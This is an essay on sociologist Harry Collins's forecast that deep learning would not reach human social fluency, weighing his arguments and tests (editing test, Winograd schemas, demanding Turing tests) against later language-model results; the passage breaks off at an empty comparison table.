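# Harry Collins's 2018 forecast that deep learning would not reach human social fluency

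## What Collins forecast in 2018, and why

Harry Collins is a sociologist of science at Cardiff University who spent decades among the physicists searching for gravitational waves. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018) he forecast that no computer would become fluent in a human language without taking part in human society, and that improving the AI of the time would not be enough to make one fluent. He calls the ability at issue social fluency, which means speaking and acting as a competent member of a social group does, and adjusting to context as that member would. The book's subtitle, *Against Humanity's Surrender to Computers*, refers to a separate thesis, that people defer too readily to unintelligent machines.

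### The ideas behind the forecast

Collins's forecast was about deep learning, in which engineers train a neural network, a program made of many simple units arranged in layers and joined by connections of adjustable strength. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, describes the training as guesswork under supervision. The network makes a guess about an input, for instance that a grid of pixels is the letter A. Feedback marks the guess as better or worse, the connections shift so that better guesses become more likely, and the cycle repeats until performance is good. A neural network finds its own patterns, whereas earlier AI researchers mostly wrote the rules themselves, often after interviewing experts, and their programs went out of date as soon as the world changed. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute reviewed Collins's 2018 book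 in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020). He attributes the technique's sudden success to the huge datasets that the internet supplied and the computing power to process them.

Collins used the Turing test as his standard, which the computer pioneer Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing adapted the test from a party game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and he suggested that five minutes would be enough. In *Turing Test*, an essay for The Conversation, Collins dismisses the five-minute version but defends the idea because he regards it as a test of linguistic fluency. He adds that the judge and the human player have to share a culture, and that the computer has to emulate it.

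Collins uses socialisation to explain why conversation reveals so much. Socialisation is the process by which a person learns a group's language and unwritten understandings by living and talking among its members. Much of what people pick up this way is tacit knowledge, which they use but have not written down and often could not. For example, anyone can pass as a wearer of shoelaces by lying, but it is far harder to pass as a physicist when a physicist is asking the questions, because physicists share understandings that an outsider does not know exist.

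Collins and Evans (2015) report in *Expertise Revisited I* that, towards the end of the 1990s, Collins noticed he was having technical conversations like those between physicists, although he was not a physicist. He called this ability interactional expertise: command of a specialist group's language gained by talking with its members, without practising the specialism. In 2000 he argued heatedly with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, about whether work on a 40-metre prototype had taught the team enough about noise to justify building machines four kilometres long. Later he took part in an imitation game, a Turing test with a human pretender in place of the computer, and, as Baum recounts, gravitational-wave physicists could not tell him from another physicist in their field.

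### The two claims and their dates

The website Conversational Leadership reproduces the forecast from the book as two sentences, which come to this:

1. Without being "fully embedded in normal human society", no computer will master a natural language, get through a severe Turing test or have human-like intelligence in full.
2. Full embedding will not come about "as a result of incremental progress based on current techniques".

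Collins uses "embedding in society" to mean taking part in a society's life and conversation closely enough to absorb its changing understandings. His "severe test" is one that tests how well a machine understands social context, including whether it can make sense of broken or incomplete language.

Together, the claims entail that incremental improvement of 2018 methods will never produce a machine that passes such a test. If such a machine did pass, at least one claim would be false, but the pass alone would not be enough to determine which. A machine might be able to become fluent without being embedded. Or training on enough human material might embed a machine, in which case embedding could still be necessary and only the pessimism about technique would be wrong. The wording also doesn't specify how big a change must be before it no longer counts as incremental.

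A decade earlier, in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, Collins (2008) had already argued that machines would keep failing any properly constructed Turing test until someone found a way of "embedding" them in social life. He added that nobody had any idea how to do this. The book added a judgement on deep learning, which was by then far more impressive than anything he had criticised before.

He was more guarded about timing. In his essay on the Turing test, he wrote that no machine will pass "in the foreseeable future" and that there is "no obvious route" to machines that share in human culture deeply enough. Firmer dates appear only in what he said about Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist he chose as his foil. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil keeps to a prediction from his earlier books that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He puts the singularity, his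 name for a change too radical for people to comprehend at their present level of intelligence, at around 2045.

Justin Richards, interviewing Collins about the book for BCS, a British professional body for computing, asked about 2029 as the year a machine would pass the Turing test. Collins praised Kurzweil for admitting that no machine had passed yet, but did not agree that "we can foresee a way that it will", provided the test was good enough. This is a weaker claim than saying that a machine could not pass by 2029. He was blunter about 2045. In *Computer says*, a review for the British Psychological Society, Timms (2018) reports his view that AI will not exceed human intelligence by then, because current deep learning was not designed to achieve the flexibility of human language.

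Collins thought success highly unlikely given the state of the technology, but not impossible in principle. A reader who reviewed the book under the name quippe stresses this point. By 2021 Collins had softened a little. In *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics* (Collins 2021), he allows that the deep-learning community might or might not succeed by hugely increasing the capacity of its artificial brains, and says that he would be delighted to see a machine pass a properly demanding test. He also records an opposing forecast from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, who conceded that translation programs still got some very simple sentences wrong but expected current techniques to solve the problem sooner or later.

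### The argument, premise by premise

Collins begins by saying that ambitious AI researchers try to reproduce the human brain, but that a brain produces human intelligence only when it works among other people. His evidence is that feral children, who grow up outside society, do not develop normal human capacities. This is good evidence about human brains but weaker evidence about machines, which may reach the same ability in a different way.

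Collins's main example of something that belongs to a group is language. No individual decides what English words mean, and the meanings keep shifting. Collins compares a speaker to a thermometer in a liquid. A person's fluency depends on the surrounding society as the thermometer's reading depends on the liquid's temperature, and a thermometer taken out of the liquid soon stops tracking that temperature. The comparison rests on a sociological reading of the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Peter Winch, in which a group's concepts and its social life are inseparable. On this view, someone outside the group's social life would also lack some of its concepts, even with a large dictionary.

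If language is like that, people become fluent by joining in. Collins is generalising from his own kind of sociology, in which researchers live among the people they study until they can make the same everyday judgements. He thought a machine would have to do something similar. Baum calls this the book's distinctive contribution.

Collins's last premise is that deep learning instead finds patterns in precedents. He had Google Translate translate a sentence from cricket, "I field at short leg", into another language and back. Short leg is a fielding position close to the batter. The sentence came back intact from Hindi and Afrikaans, which are languages of countries where people play cricket. It came back from French as "I plant with short leg" and from Chinese as "I'm on short legs". When Baum repeated the experiment for his review, the Chinese translation came back slightly different but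 still wrong.

Baum thinks the program failed because it has no internal model of cricket, or even of grammar. He is an American who does not know what a short leg is, yet he could see that the translation had turned a verb into a noun. Collins thinks the program failed because it is not part of a society that plays cricket. A third possible explanation, implied by Hinton's optimism, is that it had simply not seen enough text. Collins countered in 2021 that engineers can easily make a computer cope with any one example after someone has pointed it out, and that merely discussing an example puts more text about it on the internet. But each example, he argued, stands for an indefinite number of others, which people can invent at will or which arise as society changes. Machines therefore had to be judged on new cases.

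For a related reason, deep learning's success at games did not persuade Collins. The program AlphaZero taught itself within days to play chess and Go better than any human champion, but it worked with fixed rules and a fixed goal, which conversation lacks.

Collins told Richards that two diagrams in the book sum up the whole argument. The first, on page 132, is a cartoon of a person called Sam whose brain follows Kurzweil's theory, in which the brain is a hierarchy of pattern recognisers. Low levels pick out simple features, higher levels combine them into objects, and feedback runs both up and down, so the higher levels can reject what the lower ones propose. People who know about brains had told Collins that this was far too simple, but he accepted it for the sake of argument.

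The second diagram, on page 134, adds a top layer made up of the pattern recognisers in the brains of everyone else in Sam's social groups. For example, Sam's eyes and lower levels can register a long flat piece of wood, but Sam gets the category "cricket bat" from living where people play cricket. Someone raised elsewhere has nothing at the top level for the shape to match, and so will not see it as a bat.

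According to a review in the Norwegian newspaper Ny Tid, Kurzweil answered such critics by arguing that if recognising patterns does not amount to understanding, then people do not understand anything either. Collins replied that recognition is a small part of knowledge, and that people also keep acquiring new ways of dividing up the world, which differ between cultures and constantly change. He thought the connection to the top layer was missing, but he never really objected to the mechanism itself. In 2021 he called hierarchical pattern recognisers the most promising route to human-like intelligence, though he warned that his hunch on such a matter was not worth much.

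For the same reason, Collins did not expect much from writing common sense into programs by hand, which the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis proposed as a remedy for the faults of deep learning. He agreed with them that a learner needs some built-in foundation of perception. But he thought the foundation had to be shallow, because a machine built with the outlook of Western science could not absorb a different culture as a child does.

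### Whether a machine needs a body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known critic of AI for several decades, held that computers could not act intelligently because they had no bodies. Collins disputed this in a 1996 review titled *Embedded or embodied?*, which contrasts being embedded in social life with having a body.

Dreyfus had argued that to know what a chair is, you need the kind of body that sits. Wittgenstein had remarked that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it. Collins agreed, but he thought this was because nearly all the lion's companions had lions' bodies and interests. If a cub with a gift for speech were raised in a human household, he argued, it would learn to talk about chairs as we do, despite its different body. On this view, bodies shape the language of a group, but an individual can learn that language without having the typical body. Collins and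 Evans call this the separation principle.

The real-life case was Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, almost totally disabled from birth and, by Sacks's account, completely fluent. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, had cited her as evidence against Dreyfus. Collins agreed with Lenat that intelligence did not depend on much of a body, but still denied that computers could be intelligent, because he thought nobody could socialise them. Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger answered that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back and a sense of both. By 2008 the disagreement had narrowed to how minimal a body could be, and Collins suggested that the key might be how much body a machine needs to be embedded. In a 2017 talk, *Artificial Intelligence, language and the net*, he put his view of the body more crudely, saying that physically disabled people would be stupid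 if intelligence depended on much of a body.

Collins and Evans proposed the strongest form of this idea, the "strong interactional hypothesis", which is that someone who has only talked with practitioners can in principle become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They did not really believe it. In 2007 they began running imitation games on blindness, expecting to find where the hypothesis failed, and were surprised when they didn't. They acknowledge that Sacks was writing for another purpose and is not a reliable source on the question, and they later thought the hypothesis needed amending for congenital conditions that affect early brain development.

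This answer to Dreyfus had an implication that was easy to overlook in 2018. If someone can learn a society's understanding of chairs, tennis and interferometers from language alone, without ever touching them, then a machine that learns from language might learn it too, and deep learning was already learning from the language of the internet. Collins saw some of this. He counted it a triumph that programs trained on internet text picked up racism and sexism, since it showed "a capacity for socialisation", however sad the society they drew on. His forecast depended on a further assumption, that the language has to come through conversation. He and Evans write of immersion in spoken discourse, and Baum notes how much weight the book gives to meeting face to face. Collins's studies of people could not show whether reading on an enormous scale could replace conversation, because no person has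 ever learned a first language that way.

### Early objections

The first reviewers largely accepted Collins's forecast but disputed his reasons. Baum judged the case against deep learning "probably correct", but pointed out that Marcus and Davis had made the same case with more technical authority. He complained that Collins said little about the techniques themselves and less about the alternatives, which matters because the forecast is about what "current techniques" can do. He also doubted that language should be treated as the supreme human accomplishment for AI to match.

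Baum's main disagreement with Collins was over embedding. About a decade earlier, Baum had helped survey experts on artificial general intelligence, AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, about whether it would need a physical robot, a virtual one, or only a minimal presence through text or voice. Most thought the minimal version would probably be enough. Baum suspected they were right and that advanced AI could get by with fairly limited interaction, though he thought the question was difficult to resolve at the time. The survey is less relevant to Collins's view than Baum suggests, because it asked about bodies, and Collins was close to the majority on that question. A machine limited to text might still spend years in conversation with people. Baum contradicts Collins in suspecting that AI would need little interaction of any kind.

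Timms found persuasive the book's argument that human-like AI was a long way off, but objected that it explained everything human in the debate by sociology alone. He thought this was as overconfident in its way as Kurzweil's faith in computing. He said Collins had left out how intelligence evolved, how it varies between organisms, and how it depends on motivation and mechanisms of learning, and he noted that the word "intelligence" was not in the index.

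## The tests he proposed, and how machines did on them at the time

Collins judges machines largely by their capacity for repair, which means using context to make sense of speech or writing that is broken, incomplete or wrong. When someone mutters, the listener usually works out the words from the situation. Without repair, Collins argues, people would have to speak perfectly or keep repeating themselves.

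People also repair what machines produce, mostly without noticing. Collins's example, which he first used in a 1990 book, is his own height. He is 69 inches tall, and a calculator converts this to 175.26 centimetres, at 2.54 centimetres to the inch. Collins reads the answer as 175, because height changes with every breath and with one's hair, so nobody is exactly 175.26 centimetres tall for more than a fraction of a second. He concludes that the calculator is worse at arithmetic than he is, since part of the skill is knowing how precise to be. The right rounding depends on what the number is for, and the calculator's user supplies that knowledge. An engineer could easily program a calculator to drop the decimals, but someone cutting a 69-inch steel rod might need them.

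### The six levels

Collins uses repair to divide AI, real and imagined, into six levels.

| Level | Collins's name for it | What it covers | Turing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Engineered intelligence | Thermostats, washing machines, power-station controls | People tend not to ask |
| II | Asymmetrical prostheses | Machines that do a job a person once did, such as Siri and Alexa, while people repair their errors | Might pass an easy one |
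| III | Symmetrical culture-consumers | Machines that repair people's errors as well as people repair theirs | Passes a demanding one |
| IV | Humanity-challenging culture-consumers | The same ability, achieved in the way humans achieve it | Passes a demanding one |
| V | Autonomous human-like society | Groups of machines that develop human-like cultures of their own | Passes a demanding one |
| VI | Autonomous alien society | Machines with a non-human kind of intelligence | Nobody would know what to ask |

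The border between Levels I and II depends on how far people believe that a device is really thinking. It is fuzzy, and Collins doesn't think it matters much. He thinks machines would need human-like bodies at Level V. In his view, an individual can manage without such a body, but a group cannot create and sustain a culture without bodies suited to its activities. A society of talking dogs might invent a language, but it would not keep a word for "tennis racket" for long unless the dogs stayed in touch with people.

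Collins's forecast concerns the step from Level II to Level III. At Level II, people repair what the machine produces, but the machine copes badly when they are vague or careless. At Level III, each repairs what the other produces, with equal sensitivity to context. Collins called the jump huge and thought it would take a machine "effortlessly embedded into society". In 2021 he still placed the best AI at the top end of Level II, including AlphaZero, the champion chess and Go program. He wrote that to show Level III ability, AlphaZero would have had to make small talk before a game in April 2020 about how its opponent was getting on in the coronavirus crisis.

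Level III sets a standard only for performance, so the machine need not be conscious or work like a brain. Collins counts HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as an example. He said that once a machine reached Level III by passing a demanding Turing Test, he would be "ready to say that human intelligence has been simulated artificially", provided that AI enthusiasts had not moved the goalposts by using tricks to convince an audience. He knew that the enthusiasts made the same complaint about critics, who tend to decide that whatever a machine has just achieved was never real intelligence. He answered that AI researchers should be the first to point out what they have not yet achieved, as he thought physicists were. His condition about tricks is reasonable, but it leaves room for argument over what counts as one.

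### The editing test

Collins had proposed a written test of repair two decades before the book, in *The editing test for the deep problem of AI* (1997). He argued there that all the problems of AI are forms of one problem, which is how to make a computer that learns from its surroundings, including its social ones, as humans do. One symptom is "interpretative asymmetry", meaning that people skilfully repair flawed speech, text and handwriting, and computers fail to match them. Short passages of typed text are enough to reveal this asymmetry, so in the test a person and a machine correct the same flawed passages and a judge compares the results. Collins returned to the idea in the book's tenth chapter, "The Editing Test and Other New Versions of the Turing Test".

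Spelling may seem an odd place to look for a shared culture. But to correct a text, an editor has to work out what the writer was trying to do, and sometimes the writer meant to misspell. The following passage is invented for illustration and is not one of Collins's:

> Our five-year-old left a note on the fridge saying she had given the dog "two sossidges". We have kept it becuase she will never spell it that way again.

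A simple spell-checker flags "becuase" and "sossidges". A good editor corrects only "becuase", since the second sentence makes no sense without the child's spelling. To see this, the editor has to know that young children spell by ear, that they grow out of it, and that parents are fond of such mistakes.

A machine could also get the passage right by following a crude rule, such as never altering anything inside quotation marks. The judge can catch this by changing the story, which is why Collins insisted on new examples. Suppose the bank has written to say that an account is "overdrwan", and the family has kept the letter for its accountant. Now the misspelling is almost certainly the writer's own, and the editor should correct it.

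The editing test compares a machine with a person, so it has no fixed pass mark. Because good editors disagree with each other, a judge would need to see several people's corrections before attributing a difference to the machine. Collins thought predictive text and spell-checkers showed that their developers knew there was a problem, but he called the products "clunky toys". This was his opinion of some everyday software, and he did not give a score.

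### Winograd schemas

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, where the change alters what a pronoun refers to. Nothing is misspelled or missing, but the reader still has to use context. In one version of the standard example, the trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large, and in the other, because it's too small. Grammar allows "it" to mean the trophy or the suitcase in both sentences. Davis (2016), in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, explains that readers use their knowledge that a small object can fit in a large container but not the other way round, so "it" must be the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second.

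Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed a test made of such pairs as an alternative to the Turing test. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions that a pair must meet. The answer must not be obvious just from knowing which descriptions suit which nouns. This rules out a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were carcinogenic, since women cannot be carcinogenic. The answer also must not follow from words that often occur together, such as "racecar" and "fast". The machine sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Any shortcut that ignores the crucial word, such as always picking the nearest noun, will be right for one sentence of the pair and wrong for the other, so it will score 50% on average.

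Levesque wanted to replace the Turing test, but Collins wanted to keep it and include questions like these. He also told readers to try the trophy sentence on their phones, by having Google Translate put both versions into French, which has no neutral word for "it". A trophy is masculine (*le trophée*) and a suitcase is feminine (*la valise*), so the pronoun should be *il* when the thing is too large and *elle* when it is too small. Collins reported that the program did not change the pronoun. He described such exercises to Richards as "disenchantment devices", because they stop people being enchanted by a computer's apparent intelligence.

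This shows that the program failed, but it's less clear why. In July 2016 Davis had Google Translate, Bing Translate and Yandex translate "The girls sang a song and they danced" into French. All three used the masculine *ils* for "they", although the girls were the only people in the sentence. He could not find any English sentence that the programs would translate with a feminine plural pronoun. Masculine plurals also cover mixed groups and are probably more common in text, so the masculine was a sensible default for a program that could not work out who "they" were. If Google Translate also favoured the masculine in the singular, it would have got the "too large" sentence right by luck and the "too small" sentence wrong, regardless of any information it had about suitcases.

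The trophy example may also test less culture than Collins suggests. He says that a reader has to understand "the cultural and practical world of trophies and suitcases". He points out that a small trophy does not exactly "fit" a large suitcase, yet an English speaker knows that this is not the sense intended. That is a fair point about English, but the example mostly tests physical knowledge that people would have in any society with containers. Other schemas suit his argument better, such as one from Kocijan and colleagues in which Bob paid for Charlie's college education, but Charlie now acts as though it never happened, and "he" is either very hurt or very ungrateful. They note that this schema might not work so well where college is nearly free.

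They also report that Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would lead clever engineers to find brute-force ways of resolving pronouns without making any progress on understanding. He thought Winograd's sentence was a great example, but only one type among thousands. This objection applies less to Collins, because he used schemas alongside other tests.

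### The 2016 contest

The Winograd Schema Challenge took place only once. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by the organisers Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, dates it to 11 July 2016, at IJCAI-16, an international AI conference in New York. The organisers planned two rounds. The first had 60 ordinary pronoun problems, because true schemas are hard to write. In a typical problem, from a children's book, a donkey wishes that a wart on its hind leg would disappear, "and it did", and the machine has to say what disappeared. The second round was to use sentences from true schemas. According to the organisers' report, *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, a system could win $25,000 if it scored at least 90% in both rounds and came within 5% of human performance.

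The organisers had first tested the material on 21 fluent English speakers, as they describe in *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*. The speakers gave the intended answer 91% of the time overall. The organisers then selected 60 problems on which people agreed especially well, and on those the speakers gave the intended answer nearly 97% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 44% on the pool of 108 problems from which the 60 came, compared with 50% on true schemas, because some of the problems had three, four or five possible answers.

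Four contestants entered six systems, and none reached the second round. The two best, both by Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China, got 35 of 60 problems right (58.33%), whereas guessing would have got about 26. They reached that score only after the organisers corrected punctuation in the input files that had caused problems for Liu's programs. Davis and colleagues report that on the original files no system scored above 48.33%, and the weakest got 19 problems right, fewer than guessing would have.

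Collins's two accounts of the contest differ. In his essay on the Turing test, he correctly dates it to 2016 and says the machines "failed miserably". He adds that the large AI firms stayed away because they knew they would fail, but he doesn't say how he knows their reasons. In a footnote written in 2024, he says Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern reported on the New York test in 2012, but that is the year they published a paper proposing it. The footnote also says that AI companies either refused to take part or had machines that performed "abjectly". The organisers list two independent researchers and two people from universities as the contestants, and no companies. Collins is right that the machines did badly, but they were not the best the industry could have entered. They also never attempted the true schemas, because the second round didn't take place.

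Even so, this was the best measurement of machines on any of Collins's tests at the time. Its organisers supplied a published set of problems, a human baseline and a numerical pass mark.

### Round-trip translation

Collins's cricket sentence was another test of this kind. It kept its meaning when translated into Hindi or Afrikaans and back, but not when translated into French or Chinese and back. This method is useful because the judge needs to know only one language. Baum presumes that the sentence keeps its meaning when speakers of the other language commonly use a comparable phrase, because the program then has precedents to draw on.

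The method exposes failure better than it proves success. A program that swapped each word for a dictionary equivalent and then swapped it back would return the sentence perfectly, even if the Hindi version in between made no sense. When the sentence comes back wrong, the judge can't tell which translation introduced the mistake. One sentence in four languages is a demonstration, with no pass mark and no count of how often the program would fail on other sentences. A fluent English speaker from a country without cricket might mistranslate the sentence too, which is one reason a fair test has to compare the machine with people from a particular culture.

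### The demanding Turing Test

Collins's severe test of his forecast is the demanding Turing Test, in which the machine has to pass as a member of the culture that the judge and the human player share. In Baum's summary, highly skilled judges ask a wide range of questions for far longer than Turing's five minutes. The judge and the human player also have to act as human as possible.

Collins explains the last requirement with ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist and that some patients took for a real one. The patients did not know to look out for a fake, and they had no human therapist's answers to compare with the program's. ELIZA also imitated a school of therapy whose practitioners say as little as possible, so its conversations contained hardly any culture to test. Collins was no more impressed by later claims that a program had passed, many of which came from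 the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test competition. In 2021 he stated that no machine could pass a demanding test, citing as evidence that machines still failed on simple sentences. That argument is sensible if the full test would include such sentences, but it does not replace running the test.

Because the test is of understanding text, Collins wants computers judged against "the top few percent of copy-editors". This is a much higher standard than social fluency, since most competent members of a society are not outstanding copy-editors. A machine could fall short of it and still write and correct text as well as an ordinary fluent speaker, so failure would not show that the machine lacked what ordinary people get from socialisation.

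Collins had passed a human version of this test, an imitation game in which he posed as a gravitational-wave physicist. He played it in the mid-2000s, after studying the field on and off since 1972, and *Nature* reported the result in 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges". *An Imitation Game concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016) describes a second, more elaborate attempt. Professor Sathyaprakash, a Cardiff physicist, set eight technical questions, which Collins answered along with gravitational-wave physicists, other kinds of physicists and other sociologists. Collins's marks compared well with those of the gravitational-wave physicists.

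The result supports his idea of interactional expertise, but the test had only eight questions, and they covered only specialist knowledge. Everyone who took part already had ordinary social fluency, which a machine would also have to demonstrate.

The second game was also easier to score than a demanding Turing Test for machines. In Baum's wording, a machine passes the test if the judge "cannot reliably discern" which player is human. The result depends on the number of judges, how long they have and how often they may guess correctly, but neither Collins's essay nor his 2021 paper gives figures for these. One way to fill this gap, based on the physics game, is to give the same questions to members of the group and to outsiders, and require the machine to score like the members.

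## How later language models did on those tests

### Winograd schemas

Machines came close to human performance on Winograd schemas within two years of Collins's book. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first better-than-chance score on the original collection was 57.1%, in 2018. In May 2019 a team including Vid Kocijan reached 72.5%, and that November another team reached 90.1%. Kocijan and colleagues put human performance at around 95%.

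The 2019 systems were language models, neural networks that learn by predicting words in huge amounts of text. The teams trained them further on pronoun problems like those in the test. Today's chatbots run on much bigger networks of this kind, called large language models (LLMs), which developers usually train further using human feedback.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include some of the Winograd Schema Challenge's creators, called it defeated but did not think the programs that beat it had acquired common sense. Some of the schemas broke the challenge's rules because a program could choose correctly from word associations alone. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People repair roofs and remove trees. Other researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set had this flaw. Another group blamed the high scores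 on lax scoring and answers leaking from the training text as well as this flaw, and found that scores fell significantly once they corrected for these problems.

Ernest Davis told Collins about the 90% figure in September 2020, and Collins replied in his 2021 paper. He thought the success came from ad hoc engineering fixes, which he called "Band-aids". He also put normal human performance at around 100%, and thought the remaining gap was qualitative, not quantitative. He added that machines still failed at many similar problems, so his argument stood. But he allowed that there was "a nice argument to be had" about whether steady success of this kind shows how people think.

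The claim about quality is the weakest part of this reply. If people score about 95%, the machine was five points behind, and a gap that small shows a different kind of ability only if the machine made mistakes that people would never make. Collins did not analyse the mistakes. The charge of ad hoc engineering fits the 90.1% system, which had been trained on similar problems, better than it fits GPT-3, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Relying on Davis's account, Collins acknowledged that GPT-3 was also much better at Winograd schemas than earlier machines.

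For the unsolved problems, Collins relied on tests of GPT-3 that Marcus and Davis described in *MIT Technology Review* in August 2020. They asked the model questions that needed common sense, and Collins reports that they found no significant improvement in understanding over earlier programs. GPT-3 is now six years old. The questions have been on the internet since 2020, so a current model could answer them all correctly and still lack that understanding. Someone would have to ask new questions of the same kind to test it by Collins's own standard.

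The same problem affects the schemas. Kocijan and colleagues mention that Davis wrote 60 more in 2015 and kept them unpublished, which would make them a better test than the famous ones. Other researchers tried to solve the problem with scale. WinoGrande, from 2019, has about 44,000 problems written by crowd workers, and its makers automatically filtered out those that were too easy for machines. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) notes that it was still less challenging for LLMs than the makers had expected. Kocijan and colleagues add that many of its problems fall well short of the original rules.

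High scores on WinoGrande also depend on the wording. *WinoWhat* (2025) paraphrased the sentences in its validation set, and every model tested did worse on the paraphrases, in every category of common sense. To check whether the models had memorised the originals, the paper compared 100 problems known to be in training data with 100 that the models had not seen. Paraphrasing lowered the scores on both, so memorisation doesn't seem to be the explanation. Someone who understands a sentence should do about as well on an equally clear paraphrase, so the models probably still got some help from accidental features of the originals.

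*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) compared LLMs with older systems built specifically to work out what pronouns refer to. The LLMs were better at Winograd schemas, but the specialised systems were better at certain pronouns in real text. This would be odd in a person, since someone who can manage the tricky cases can usually manage the everyday ones. However, the largest LLM tested was a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (adjustable connections), which was well behind the strongest models of 2026.

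Collins's version of the test relied on French pronouns, whose gender shows which noun the translator has chosen. Kocijan and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, people who adapt schemas for languages with grammatical gender have to change them so that the pronoun doesn't reveal the answer. In 2021 Collins still cited the trophy sentence as one that nobody could get a machine to translate reliably. It has since become useless as a test because it has appeared in hundreds of articles.

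Culture-bound wording is harder to prepare for. In one schema in the Estonian dataset, "cheap" is translated as *maitsetu* ("tacky") because a literal translation would have made the sentence less clear. A translator has to notice which sense of "cheap" the writer meant, much as Google Translate had to treat "short leg" as a fielding position in cricket. Answering a schema that someone has already translated well does not test this skill.

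### Turing tests

LLMs have done best on the test Collins considered most important, though in easier versions than his. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who worked together at the University of California San Diego, have run several. In the earliest, described in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), the best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games. Real people passed in 66%, and ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, passed in 22%. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), GPT-4 passed in 54% of games. The interrogators in that test talked to only one partner at a time, so they had no human answers to compare with the machine's.

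The next experiment removed that weakness. Jones and Bergen first reported it in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), and then more fully in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the person being questioned.

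The researchers gave some models a "persona" prompt, telling them to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. They gave other models some background information and told them only to convince the interrogator that they were human. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50%.

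| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
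| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the real person. They usually recognized ELIZA as a machine, so they were not just guessing. Some chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

Five minutes left little time for two conversations, and the median conversation had only eight messages, about four of them from the interrogator. Jones and Bergen therefore ran the 15-minute version with another 205 people from Prolific and did not let them finish early. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Conversations were nearly three times as long, but interrogators still did no better than chance against either LLM. Llama's score fell from 65% to 56%, though a difference of that size between two samples could easily be luck.

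### Trials with a different verdict

A stricter trial in New Zealand had the opposite result. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) set no time limit, put the interrogator and the human contestant in separate rooms, and let each participant play only once. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. The researchers also ran Turing's original party game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and interrogators were right in only 16 of 37 games. They interpret Turing's standard as requiring a machine to fool interrogators as often as the man does, and GPT-4-Turbo fell far short of it.

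They suggest that other machines may have passed because of short time limits, but their data give little support for this. Game length did not predict whether the interrogator was right, and the interrogator was right in all of the few games that ended within five minutes. The model and its instructions are a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model, and its prompt told it to be a student who answered formally, in no more than two sentences, with frequent grammatical errors. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA. The two results are compatible if a model needs both enough ability and a convincing character to play.

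Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, showed how much the format can matter by using the same small model in two tests. In one, participants chatted with a single partner for two minutes and correctly identified the model only 44% of the time when it had a persona. In the stricter test, participants talked to a person and the model at the same time for five minutes, had to pass a quiz on the instructions, and earned a bonus for a correct answer. They identified the model in 22 of 31 games (71%) when it had a persona and in 27 of 29 when it did not.

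So many things changed between the two tests that it's impossible to know which changes helped. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, also had only about one billion parameters, compared with 405 billion for the Llama that passed in San Diego, so we can infer very little about stronger models from its failure. But the experiment shows that the same machine can pass an easy test and fail a harder one, as Collins had always maintained.

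Rahimov and colleagues also object to the 2024 test in which GPT-4 reached 54%. They argue that no machine should score above 50% on a test of whether it resembles a person, so a higher score must mean the experiment was flawed. The same objection applies to GPT-4.5's later score of 73%. Jones and Bergen's explanation for that score is that interrogators compare each partner with their own idea of how people behave, and that a machine can fit that idea better than some real people do. This is plausible, but it means that a very high score is evidence of skill at matching expectations, not evidence that GPT-4.5 is more socially fluent than the undergraduates it beat.

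### How close the trials came to Collins's test

None of these trials ran Collins's full protocol. The table compares them with what he asked for.

| Collins's requirement | Jones and Bergen | Temtsin and colleagues | Rahimov and colleagues, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
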